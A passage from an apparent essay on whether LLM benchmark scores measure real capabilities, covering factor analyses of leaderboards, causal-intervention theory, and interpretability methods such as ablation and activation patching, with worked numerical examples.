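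Later studies had more models and tended to find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They could not fit factors taken from a theory of human abilities, but a statistical model with two factors did fit (CFI 0.984, RMSEA 0.089). One of the two, which they named "artificial general ability", accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

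The 2026 paper calls this strong evidence for a general capability factor, but a good fit doesn't establish a cause. Borsboom and colleagues mention a case in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test items. The tosses perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model, although nobody has an ability to toss heads. Correlations also can't show whether a latent variable is continuous, because a model with one continuous factor can produce the same correlations as a model with two types of test-taker.

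*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2025 master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, tests whether the dominant factor is merely a stand-in for model size. People don't come with a published number that predicts most of their test results, but many language models do, namely their number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Kearns therefore puts size into the equations, in what he calls the structured capabilities model:

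capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + residual

score = loadings × capabilities + error

Each task has a loading on each of several capabilities. Kearns also replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that rises from the level of random guessing and flattens out near 100%.

Kearns fitted four versions, with and without size and with and without the curve, to the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In the version with neither size nor the curve, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors captured, and size predicted about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In the version with both, no factor dominated, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced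 by size.

Kearns's own results support a weaker claim. The version with the curve but without size had almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve apparently broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed the pattern little. When Kearns removed the part of each task's scores that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of what the tasks have in common but leaves much of it unexplained.

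The measures of fit are also mixed. With the curve included, the CFI was better without size (0.984) than with it (0.978), but two indices that take both fit and complexity into account were better with size. Kearns also predicted the best models' scores on a task he had left out. His average error was lower than a rival method's (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

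Because his data are purely observational, Kearns does not claim that the capabilities he describes cause the scores. He suggests intervening on the circuits inside the networks as a next step.

### Which models make up the population?

A factor analysis of people usually assumes that they are a sample from some population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, ask what the corresponding population of language models would be. The OpenLLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are fine-tuned versions of a small number of pretrained models.

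This matters for the correlations. Take two families of four models each:

| Family | Scores on tests 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| First | (38, 43), (38, 47), (42, 43), (42, 47) |
| Second | (78, 83), (78, 87), (82, 83), (82, 87) |

The two tests don't correlate within either family, but they correlate at 0.99 across all eight models because the second family had a better ancestor. An analyst who treats the eight models as independent will be far too confident, since the correlation rests on a single difference between two ancestors. The two types of model would also look like different levels of one continuous ability.

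Ilić and Gignac reduce this problem by removing redundant models, but even a carefully selected set of models is not a random sample of any population. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes so quickly that its factors may not be stable.

It isn't obvious what counts as one test-taker. Sühr and colleagues point out that some researchers treat a model as an individual, while others compare the distribution of its answers with that of a whole human population. Still others use prompts to create many personas from a single model. A factor that fitted the differences between a hundred personas would describe how prompts change the answers of one model with fixed weights, and it might not be the factor that distinguishes one model from another.

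They also question whether a benchmark works in the same way for all models. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | attribute, group) = P(score | attribute)

Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, with 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. Suppose we look only at these two subjects and fine-tune a model so that its accuracy rises by ten percentage points in law and stays the same in chemistry. Its average over all the questions rises by about 8.5 points, whereas the same improvement in chemistry alone would have added only about 1.5. If the score is supposed to measure general intelligence, the model fine-tuned on law now scores higher than an equally intelligent model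 fine-tuned on chemistry. The benchmark can still rank models by how many questions they answer correctly, but that ranking no longer follows general intelligence.

Invariance between models would not establish local homogeneity, though. All four intact models in the earlier example lie on the same line, so the tests could be invariant across them, but the ablation still moved D off the line.

### Compute or mutualism?

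Even if the correlations between benchmarks are real and not just a result of some models belonging to the same family, Sühr and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may simply have compute in common. Compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and it grows with the size of the model and the amount of training text. They imagine a new benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers claim it measures general intelligence because its scores correlate with those of other intelligence benchmarks. If those other benchmarks measure something else, the same correlations are evidence against that claim.

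Compute is a plausible cause of differences between models. It is also compatible with Kearns's remaining correlation of 0.48, because two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training.

But compute can't be the attribute in a within-model claim. When the researcher ablates D's component, D's score on the first test drops by fifty points, but the compute used to train D stays the same. Compute affects answers only through what training built into the network. That may be one general ability on which all the tests depend, or a hundred separate skills that all improve with more training. In the second case, a general factor could fit the leaderboard even if no model had a general ability.

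Correlations can also arise without any common cause, as in the rival theory of intelligence on which a child's abilities strengthen each other. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed this theory under the name of mutualism. A simplified version with two abilities shows how it works. Each child has a separate limit for arithmetic and for reading, and each ability also gains half the level of the other:

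arithmetic = arithmetic limit + 0.5 × reading

reading = reading limit + 0.5 × arithmetic

If Anna's limits are 6 and 6, she ends up with 12 in both abilities. If Ben's limits are 9 in arithmetic and 6 in reading, he ends up with 16 in arithmetic and 14 in reading, so he reads better than Anna although they have the same reading limit. Across many children, if the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the two abilities will still correlate at 0.8.

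A one-factor model would fit these children well, but the equations contain no variable for general intelligence. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) concludes that under mutualism, general intelligence is an index without a causal role, and that looking for it in the genes or the brain is useless. An IQ score would then be an index like socioeconomic status. On the causal account, an arithmetic test could still validly measure arithmetic, but no test could validly measure general intelligence.

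Something similar could happen in a neural network. A model that has learned to keep track of quantities may learn more from a physics textbook, which may in turn help it with later word problems. The two skills would then improve together during training, even if they ended up in separate components. Once the weights are fixed, removing the component for one skill need not harm the other, and a researcher could get a result like (30, 84).

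Skills that depended only on compute, and never helped each other, could give the same result. So an ablation in a finished model can be evidence against a shared component, but it can't distinguish compute from mutualism. To distinguish them, researchers would have to intervene during training, for example by holding back one skill while keeping total training the same. If the skills strengthen each other, the other skill should then develop less well too.

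## When does changing something count as an intervention on the attribute?

To learn whether reasoning causes GSM8K scores, a researcher has to change the model's reasoning, and the score has to move because of that change. Ablating an attention head changes the model, but not necessarily its reasoning. When Borsboom imagined shifting Mr. Brown's attitude towards the United Nations, he could stipulate that nothing else about Mr. Brown changed. A researcher running a real experiment has to check whether anything else changed.

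### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward worked out in detail what it takes for a manipulation to affect an outcome only through its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out his account as four conditions. Let X be the supposed cause (here, reasoning ability), Y the effect (the score) and I the thing the researcher does. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

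- I alone fixes the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes;
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X (no I → Z → Y);
- nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X (no I ← C → Y);
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path I → X → Y.

The effect of X is then the difference between two settings, with the same background circumstances B in both:

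effect = (Y under do(X = x) in B) − (Y under do(X = x′) in B)

A drug trial without a placebo group breaks the ban on bypass routes. Patients who expect a pill to help may recover faster after taking it, even if the drug does nothing. The condition about the causes of I is easier to overlook. If a company gives its favourite models extra reasoning training and also cleans up their answer formatting, their GSM8K scores may rise even if the training was useless. The company's favouritism led to both changes, and the formatting alone can raise scores.

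Researchers often don't need I alone to fix X. Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2021), in *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology*, distinguish hard interventions, which take complete control of a variable, from soft ones, which leave its usual causes in place. Soft interventions can also give reliable information about causes, as Dong notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Setting the contrast of an image on a screen is a hard intervention on the contrast. Patching an activation likewise sets the activation exactly, but it is at best a soft intervention on the model's reasoning ability, which nobody knows how to set to a chosen value.

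The conditions use causal terms, so they can't explain causation to someone who has no causal notions. They are still usable because, as the encyclopedia argues, one can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y. But one does have to know that the manipulation I changed X. If the only evidence that an ablation reduced reasoning is a lower GSM8K score, the researcher has assumed that reasoning affects the score, which is the claim being tested.

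### Fat-handed manipulations

Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that psychologists can hardly avoid this when the cause they are studying is psychological. A teacher can directly vary how much feedback students get, but a therapist can't directly remove a patient's negative thoughts to see whether the anxiety goes too. The therapist has to talk to the patient, and the talk may also provide hope or company. Treatments for insomnia often combine limits on time in bed with attempts to change how patients think about sleep, so if a patient sleeps better afterwards, we don't know which change helped.

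Some arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that a benchmark score depends on two attributes of a model, reasoning and fluency (how easily it produces well-formed text):

score = 0.5 × reasoning + 0.4 × fluency

An ablation lowers reasoning by 10 units and fluency by 20. The change in the score is

0.5 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−20) = −5 − 8 = −13

A researcher who knows only that reasoning fell by 10 will divide the 13-point drop by 10 and conclude that each unit of reasoning is worth 1.3 points, when the true value is 0.5. Side effects can also hide a real cause. If the ablation had raised fluency by 12.5, the two contributions would have cancelled (−5 + 5 = 0), and reasoning would have seemed irrelevant.

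Dong argues that fat-handed manipulations can still be useful. A researcher who knows that fluency fell by 20, and knows from other experiments that each unit of fluency is worth 0.4 points, can subtract 20 × 0.4 = 8 from 13 and recover the right answer, 5 / 10 = 0.5. But this correction requires an accurate measure of the side effect. If the fluency test detects only half of the fall, the researcher subtracts 4 instead and gets 9 / 10 = 0.9.

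According to Eronen, psychologists lack good measures of side effects. To find out what else a manipulation changed, they have to measure other psychological variables, and the tests for those are as open to doubt as the test under study. Many psychologists don't check for side effects. Chester and Lasko found in a 2020 review that psychologists had either not validated most of their manipulations or had compared them only with measures of the target, which can show that the target changed but not that nothing else did. In experiments meant to make climate change feel nearer or more distant, even the checks on the target often failed.

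The figure of 1.3 can be correct, however. Woodward, in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, distinguishes the total effect of a cause from its effect along a single path. Suppose that fluency fell because reasoning fell, perhaps because a model that loses track of a problem also writes worse, and that each lost unit of reasoning lowers fluency by two units. Then the total effect of reasoning on the score is 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3, and the researcher was right. One ablation can't distinguish this case from a side effect, but lowering reasoning in a different way might. If fluency falls by 20 again, it probably depends on reasoning, and if it doesn't change, the earlier fall was probably a side effect.

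To isolate one cause, an experimenter has to hold the others fixed. Eronen (2018), in an earlier version of *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, thinks that in psychology this is realistic only for groups. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average in mood, sleep and everything else, but it doesn't keep any one person the same from one test to the next. The average effect on a group may also not describe anyone in it. If a treatment raises half of the participants' scores by 10 and lowers the other half's by 10, its average effect is zero, although it affected everyone.

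This part of Eronen's argument doesn't apply to researchers who study neural networks, because they can run one model on the same text with and without an ablation, and everything the network computes before it reaches the ablated component stays the same. The problem of fat-handed interventions remains, since everything the network computes afterwards may change.

### Is reasoning like cholesterol?

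Some manipulations give confusing results even without side effects. Total cholesterol has two main components, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). On the traditional view, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. (There is now some doubt about whether HDL itself protects anyone, but the example needs only two components with different effects.) Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, put invented numbers on the case:

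total cholesterol = LDL + HDL

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise

In their imaginary population, the two components vary equally and independently. People with one extra unit of total cholesterol therefore have, on average, half a unit more of each component, so their heart disease score is higher by 2 × ½ − ½ = ½. Someone who has seen only these data and takes total cholesterol to be the cause will predict that raising it by one unit raises the score by ½. But the score rises by 2 if the extra unit is all LDL and falls by 1 if it is all HDL.

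Dong contrasts the cholesterol case with a debate over whether obesity shortens life. Exercise and dieting both reduce obesity, but exercise may also prevent deaths in other ways, so trials of the two could disagree even if obesity itself has one definite effect. With data on the other benefits of exercise, researchers might be able to subtract them. In the cholesterol case there is nothing to subtract, because LDL and HDL make up the total, and changing the total while holding LDL fixed just means changing HDL. If the ambiguity is serious, Dong proposes dropping the total and studying the components.

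Reasoning could be composite in the same way, like Eronen's example of impaired concentration. Suppose it consists of arithmetic and of tracking what the numbers refer to, and that a set of word problems depends mostly on arithmetic:

score = 0.8 × arithmetic + 0.2 × tracking

If reasoning is the sum of arithmetic and tracking, one ablation can lower reasoning by 10 through arithmetic and lower the model's score by 8 points, while another lowers reasoning by 10 through tracking and the score by only 2. A unit of reasoning would then add no definite amount to the score. On a benchmark that weighted the two equally, at 0.5 each, both ablations would lower the score by 5 points, so each unit of reasoning would add 0.5 points. Dong makes the same point about total cholesterol, which may have a definite effect on some other aspect of health even if it has none on the heart.

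We don't yet know whether reasoning in language models divides like this, and factor analyses of leaderboards can't settle the question. A better test would lower reasoning by about the same amount in several ways and check whether the score falls equally each time. Small differences needn't matter, since Dong accepts some ambiguity in a broad variable if it is easy to measure or covers many cases.

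People may also disagree about what belongs to the whole. Dong's main example is race. Whether changing a person's race would require changing their upbringing or ancestry depends on whether those are part of race, so it is unclear what effect we are asking about. The same may be true of "reasoning", since many benchmarks also rest on contested definitions. If one definition of reasoning includes following the instructions in a problem and another doesn't, the same ablation can be a clean intervention on reasoning under one definition and fat-handed under the other.

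### Which actions count?

Jørgensen and colleagues find a related gap in causal models generally, even when everyone agrees on the variables. They distinguish actions, which people carry out in the world, from interventions, which are operations inside a causal model. A model predicts the effects of do(B = 5), but it doesn't specify which actions count as do(B = 5). Someone has to supply an interpretation, a rule that matches actions with interventions.

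They use a dialogue to illustrate the problem. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, B becomes 5 while A stays the same, and Sofia says she was right. But she would have accepted no other result, because even if B caused A, she could have kept rejecting Omar's attempts until one happened to leave A unchanged.

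Sofia's interpretation is circular: an action counts as an intervention exactly when its results match what her model predicts for that intervention. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the data from passive observation also passes every experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is surprisingly hard to avoid. For any action that changes how the variables are distributed, four reasonable-looking rules together lead straight to it:

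- if an action's results match the prediction for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention;
- no action counts as two interventions with different predicted results;
- whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers;
- an action doesn't count as an intervention if it makes variables depend on each other in ways that the model's arrows rule out.

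So anyone who wants testable predictions must give up at least one rule. We might accept only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes, even when some messier intervention would match the results. The total cholesterol model then fails, as it should. An action that adds one unit of LDL counts as raising total cholesterol by one unit, so the model predicts a rise of ½ in heart disease, but the actual rise is 2.

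Alternatively, we might accept only the simplest way of making a change. Suppose researchers pay inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some of them take up exercise to compensate. Smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to smoke, so these participants don't count. This rule requires a measure of simplicity from outside the model, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that the same model can pass with one measure and fail with another.

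Sofia's mistake is easy to make in benchmark research. Suppose a researcher is convinced that reasoning causes GSM8K scores. He counts an ablation as an intervention on reasoning whenever it lowers the score, and only then, so no experiment could prove him wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues raise a similar worry about honesty. Developers might try to make a model more honest by training it on people's ratings of its answers, or by training it with a written set of principles, and people have no shared intuition that settles whether these are the same intervention.

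The theorem is less worrying in practice than it sounds, because scientists usually know something about how an action works, whereas a circular interpretation classifies it only by its results. According to the paper, protocols and background knowledge can narrow down which actions count. A researcher who intervenes on a network knows exactly which numbers she changed, but there is no agreed rule for when a change in those numbers counts as a change in reasoning. She should therefore state her own rule before she looks at the scores.

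### Lesions, stimulation and drugs

It is possible to intervene on a human mind. Porteus's maze patients are one example, and a more famous and striking one is Henry Molaison, a man with severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of Molaison's brain. Molaison largely lost the ability to form lasting new memories. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, his IQ was 112, compared with 104 shortly before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale where 100 is average.

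This is good evidence that scores on the memory scale depend on something that largely doesn't affect scores on the intelligence test. It is weaker evidence about what the intelligence test measures. Molaison also had fewer seizures after the operation and had taken an intelligence test before it, and either might have raised his IQ score.

Other methods are reversible. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors have used the Wada test, in which they inject a sedative into an artery that supplies one side of the brain. For a few minutes the patient has to name objects and remember pictures mostly with the other side. During operations on awake patients, surgeons apply a weak current to a spot on the brain's surface and ask the patient to name pictures. If the patient repeatedly fails while the current is on, the surgeons try not to cut there. Drug trials can add random assignment and a placebo group.

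Causal claims about human tests are therefore open to experiment, but the tools are imprecise. A sedative acts on a vast number of neurons and may make the patient drowsy as well as forgetful. Doctors can ethically operate only on patients who need it, and those patients' brains may already be unusual. A surgeon also can't put the tissue back and repeat the test on a patient who has forgotten taking it. Psychologists would need "intermediate brainwashing" for that kind of forgetting, and Molaison came closest to it. A researcher who works on a network faces none of these limits, and she can also damage a randomly chosen component for comparison. But she can't learn just from having these abilities which component, if any, is involved in reasoning.

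### A standard for experiments on networks

An experiment on a network would be good evidence that an attribute causes a benchmark's scores if it met four conditions. First, the researcher needs an independent check that the attribute changed, based on some sign of it other than the benchmark score. For reasoning, she might use a different kind of problem or look for the intermediate results of a calculation in the model's activations. This check can be wrong too, but if it shares few weaknesses with the benchmark, the two are unlikely to be wrong together.

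She should also predict the size and direction of the change in the score. If the score changes by 0.5 points for each unit of reasoning, and the check shows that reasoning fell by 10 units, the score should fall by about 5 points. A fall of 13 points would count against her hypothesis or her manipulation, although it might look like an even better result. Often nobody knows how much the score should change for each unit of the attribute, or even how to define a unit. She may then only be able to predict which items the model will start to get wrong.

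The intervention should also be specific, meaning that it changes the target attribute's scores and leaves other scores alone. The researcher has to write down in advance which scores should stay the same. Otherwise, if an intervention on reasoning also lowers fluency, she can explain away the drop as a consequence of the lost reasoning.

Finally, she needs a matched control, an equally strong manipulation of the same kind that should not affect the attribute. Damaging a network often lowers its scores regardless of what the damaged part does, for instance because later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. In the fluency example, a control ablation that lowered fluency by 20 and left reasoning unchanged would lower the model's score by 8 points. The original ablation lowered it by 13, so the 10-unit drop in reasoning accounts for the remaining 5 points. That gives the true value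 of 0.5 points per unit of reasoning, and she doesn't need to know how much a unit of fluency affects the score.

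## What do ablation and activation patching measure?

A researcher who ablates part of a network has to replace that part's output with something. Replacing it with zeros may give a different result than replacing it with its average, and perhaps neither result reflects what the part normally does. So it helps to look at what such experiments measure when a model completes a single sentence before asking whether researchers can use them to study an attribute like reasoning.

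### Six runs on one fact

The model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". For every possible next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. When this logit difference is 0, the two tokens are equally likely, and when it is 4, "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome" (e⁴ ≈ 55).

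Suppose we want to know what one feed-forward block contributes. A real block outputs a long list of numbers, but we will pretend this one outputs a single number, which is 7 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, 5 for "The Colosseum is in", and 6 on average over many landmarks. Each unit of this output adds 1.5 to the logit difference, and the other components supply the rest.

| Run | Prompt | Block's output | Logit difference |
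|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Eiffel Tower | 7 | 4 |
| Zero ablation | Eiffel Tower | 0 | −6.5 |
| Mean ablation | Eiffel Tower | 6 | 2.5 |
| Resample ablation | Eiffel Tower | 5, from the Colosseum run | 1 |
| Corrupted | Colosseum | 5 | −2 |
| Patched | Colosseum | 7, from the Eiffel Tower run | 1 |

Zero ablation shows what happens if the block contributes nothing. Here the effect is misleadingly large. The model prefers "Rome" far more strongly than it does when the prompt really is about the Colosseum, because the block always outputs about 6 and the rest of the network is adjusted to that. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that, in general, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

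Mean ablation keeps the block's usual contribution and removes what the block computed about this prompt. The result depends on which prompts go into the average. If the prompts are all about landmarks, the average output may still give later layers the information that the answer should be a city. Mean ablation removes that information too if the prompts come from all sorts of text.

Resample ablation removes only what differs between two prompts, so what it measures depends on the choice of the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from an Italian translation shows where the model handles the language of the prompt, while replacing them with those from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. A component that does the same thing for both prompts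 will seem irrelevant, even if it is important. Swapping activations between two arithmetic problems therefore can't reveal a component that does the same job in every arithmetic problem.

### The recovery formula

The last two rows of the table belong to activation patching in its usual form. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs: a clean run, a corrupted run on a similar prompt with a different answer, and a patched run, which repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean one. They then calculate how much of the lost preference the patch restores:

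recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With the numbers in the table, this is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50%. A patch that has no effect recovers 0%, and one that fully restores the original preference recovers 100%.

The 50% figure depends on the output measure. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" is 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 73% after patching, so the patch recovers 71% of the lost probability. If we only count right and wrong answers, as most benchmarks do, it recovers 100%, because the model now says "Paris". On a prompt where the corrupted difference was −6, a patch that also added 3 would not change the benchmark score, because the answer would still be wrong.

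Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If the probability of "Paris" is already close to zero, such a component can hardly lower it further. They also found that the results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some earlier work on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, added random noise to the landmark's name and found evidence that the model recalls facts in a group of middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another landmark instead, the peak effect in those layers was two to five times lower. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings.

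### Necessary or sufficient

Researchers call resample ablation "noising" because it puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. They call the reverse, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, "denoising". Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring the component is sufficient to recover it. Both change the logit difference by 3 in the table, but only because the contributions are additive.

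Heimersheim and Nanda explain why noising and denoising usually give different results. Suppose a component produces the right answer only if it receives signals from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. Now suppose that either signal is enough. Denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A doesn't break it, because B still works. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly proves that patching and ablation in a simplified one-block network depend on different quantities, and that neither result bounds the other without further assumptions. In trained networks, backups may become active only after an ablation.

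Patching one component can be sufficient to change a network's answer even when that component isn't the only one that matters. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with that block's output from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Patching the second or the third block alone also changed the answer.

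Patching in a late component's clean activation can also restore performance when earlier components did the computation, because that activation already contains their results. For example, copying in the whole clean residual stream after the last layer recovers 100% of clean performance on any task, but doesn't show how the model does the task.

### Direct and indirect effects

A patched block can affect the answer in two ways. It adds to the residual stream, from which the model computes its final output, and it changes what later components compute. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after the patch responds normally. In the example, that is 1 − (−2) = 3.

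To get the direct effect, we let the block's new output reach the end of the network but hold all later components at their corrupted values. To get the indirect effect, we let later components respond to the patch but keep the block's own contribution at the end corrupted. The two effects can add up to the total effect, as when they are 1 and 2 and the total is 3, but they don't always. If the answer improves only when both the block's own contribution and a later component's response are present, the direct and indirect effects are each 0 even though the total effect is 3.

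Researchers separate these routes with path patching, in which a changed activation reaches only one chosen component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly and B strengthens or weakens A's signal.

The total effect is usually the relevant one for test validity, because an attribute may influence a score through any number of steps. Direct and indirect effects help describe the response process. For example, a component that finds the landmark's name in the sentence might have almost no direct effect on the answer "Paris", even if the model could not answer without it.

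### Swapping an intermediate result

A patch can also test a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. A model that adds three numbers, such as 2 + 3 + 4, might add the first two and then the third, or it might start with the last two. Both procedures give the same answer for any three numbers, so a model's score on an addition test can't show which one it uses.

An interchange intervention can. This is a patch that swaps one intermediate result for the value it has on another input, both in a proposed algorithm and in the network. The researcher picks the activation that she thinks holds the first intermediate sum. She runs the model on 6 + 1 + 5, saves that activation, and copies it into the run on 2 + 3 + 4. The model's answer then depends on what the activation carries:

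| The copied activation carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers, 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| the sum of the last two numbers, 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| the final answer, 12 | 12 |
| nothing relevant | 9 |

If the model answers 11 and also gives the predicted answers for many other pairs of problems, the activation behaves like the sum of the first two numbers. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If interventions on the algorithm and on the network always correspond in this way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, compares neural networks to the weather and the economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact and we need a description in terms of larger ones.

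Borsboom and colleagues asked for this kind of evidence about response processes. It is more direct than the evidence from the balance-scale studies because the researcher can change one step and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

A network can also spread an intermediate sum over many numbers, so that it corresponds to a direction in the activations rather than to a single component. Distributed alignment search looks for such a direction by keeping the network fixed and training the direction until swapping activations along it produces the answers that the algorithm predicts. The method can find structure that swapping whole components would miss, but it also gives the researcher more ways to find a match that means little.

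### Activations that no input produces

The first problem affects both ablation and patching. An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would cause, and the network's behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg warned in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) that direct interventions could break the correlations between activations and produce misleading output.

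Zero ablation can obviously produce activations outside the range that occurs naturally, but patching with real activations can too. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie within 1 unit of some centre. Measured from that centre, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying the first number from one into the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 units from the centre and therefore outside the range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that if the possible activations form a convex region, some such swap will produce a point outside it unless the region is a box lined up with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on language models, including distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones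 by more than natural ones differed from each other.

The same paper constructs a tiny network in which this matters. The network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if their outputs add up to more than 0. The researcher takes the average difference between the activations of A inputs and B inputs and adds it to the activations of each B input. She expects the network to answer A:

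| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural Bs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, changed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network answers A both times, as she predicted. But the first changed B produces that answer through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Someone who looked only at the answers would think she had found how the network normally recognises an A. In an extended version of the network, activity in unit 3 leaves the answer at A in some contexts and changes it to a third class in others, so a narrow set of test cases could miss the difference.

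According to Grant and colleagues, some unnatural activations are harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel them out. Whether the others are harmful depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that adding this vector makes the network answer A, unit 3 doesn't undermine that claim. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural activations when training the search method. In an artificial classification task, the penalty cut the measured distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange accuracy was above 99% with and without it. They caution that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

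Often a researcher can choose a better replacement. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) examines a model that estimates galaxies' redshift, which indicates their distance. Because zero ablation gives an attention head values that it never takes on real inputs, the study also copied the head's output from one galaxy to another with almost the same true redshift. The model's predictions for such pairs typically differed by about 0.035, but the patch changed predictions by less than 0.001 on average. The head therefore seems to explain very little of the difference. A realistic output from one head may still be unrealistic in combination with the other heads' outputs.

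### A route that is normally dormant

When a researcher patches along a direction instead of replacing a whole component, she can get the predicted answer from a direction that normally plays no part in producing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that merely copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

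hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Without patching, the output comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

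The patch works perfectly because it uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, not because the direction carries the value of x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, along the lines of "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom handed the ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". Its choice depends partly on which name came first. With distributed alignment search, they looked for a direction carrying this information in two places: a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and the residual stream. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% means that the average preference has reversed:

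| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

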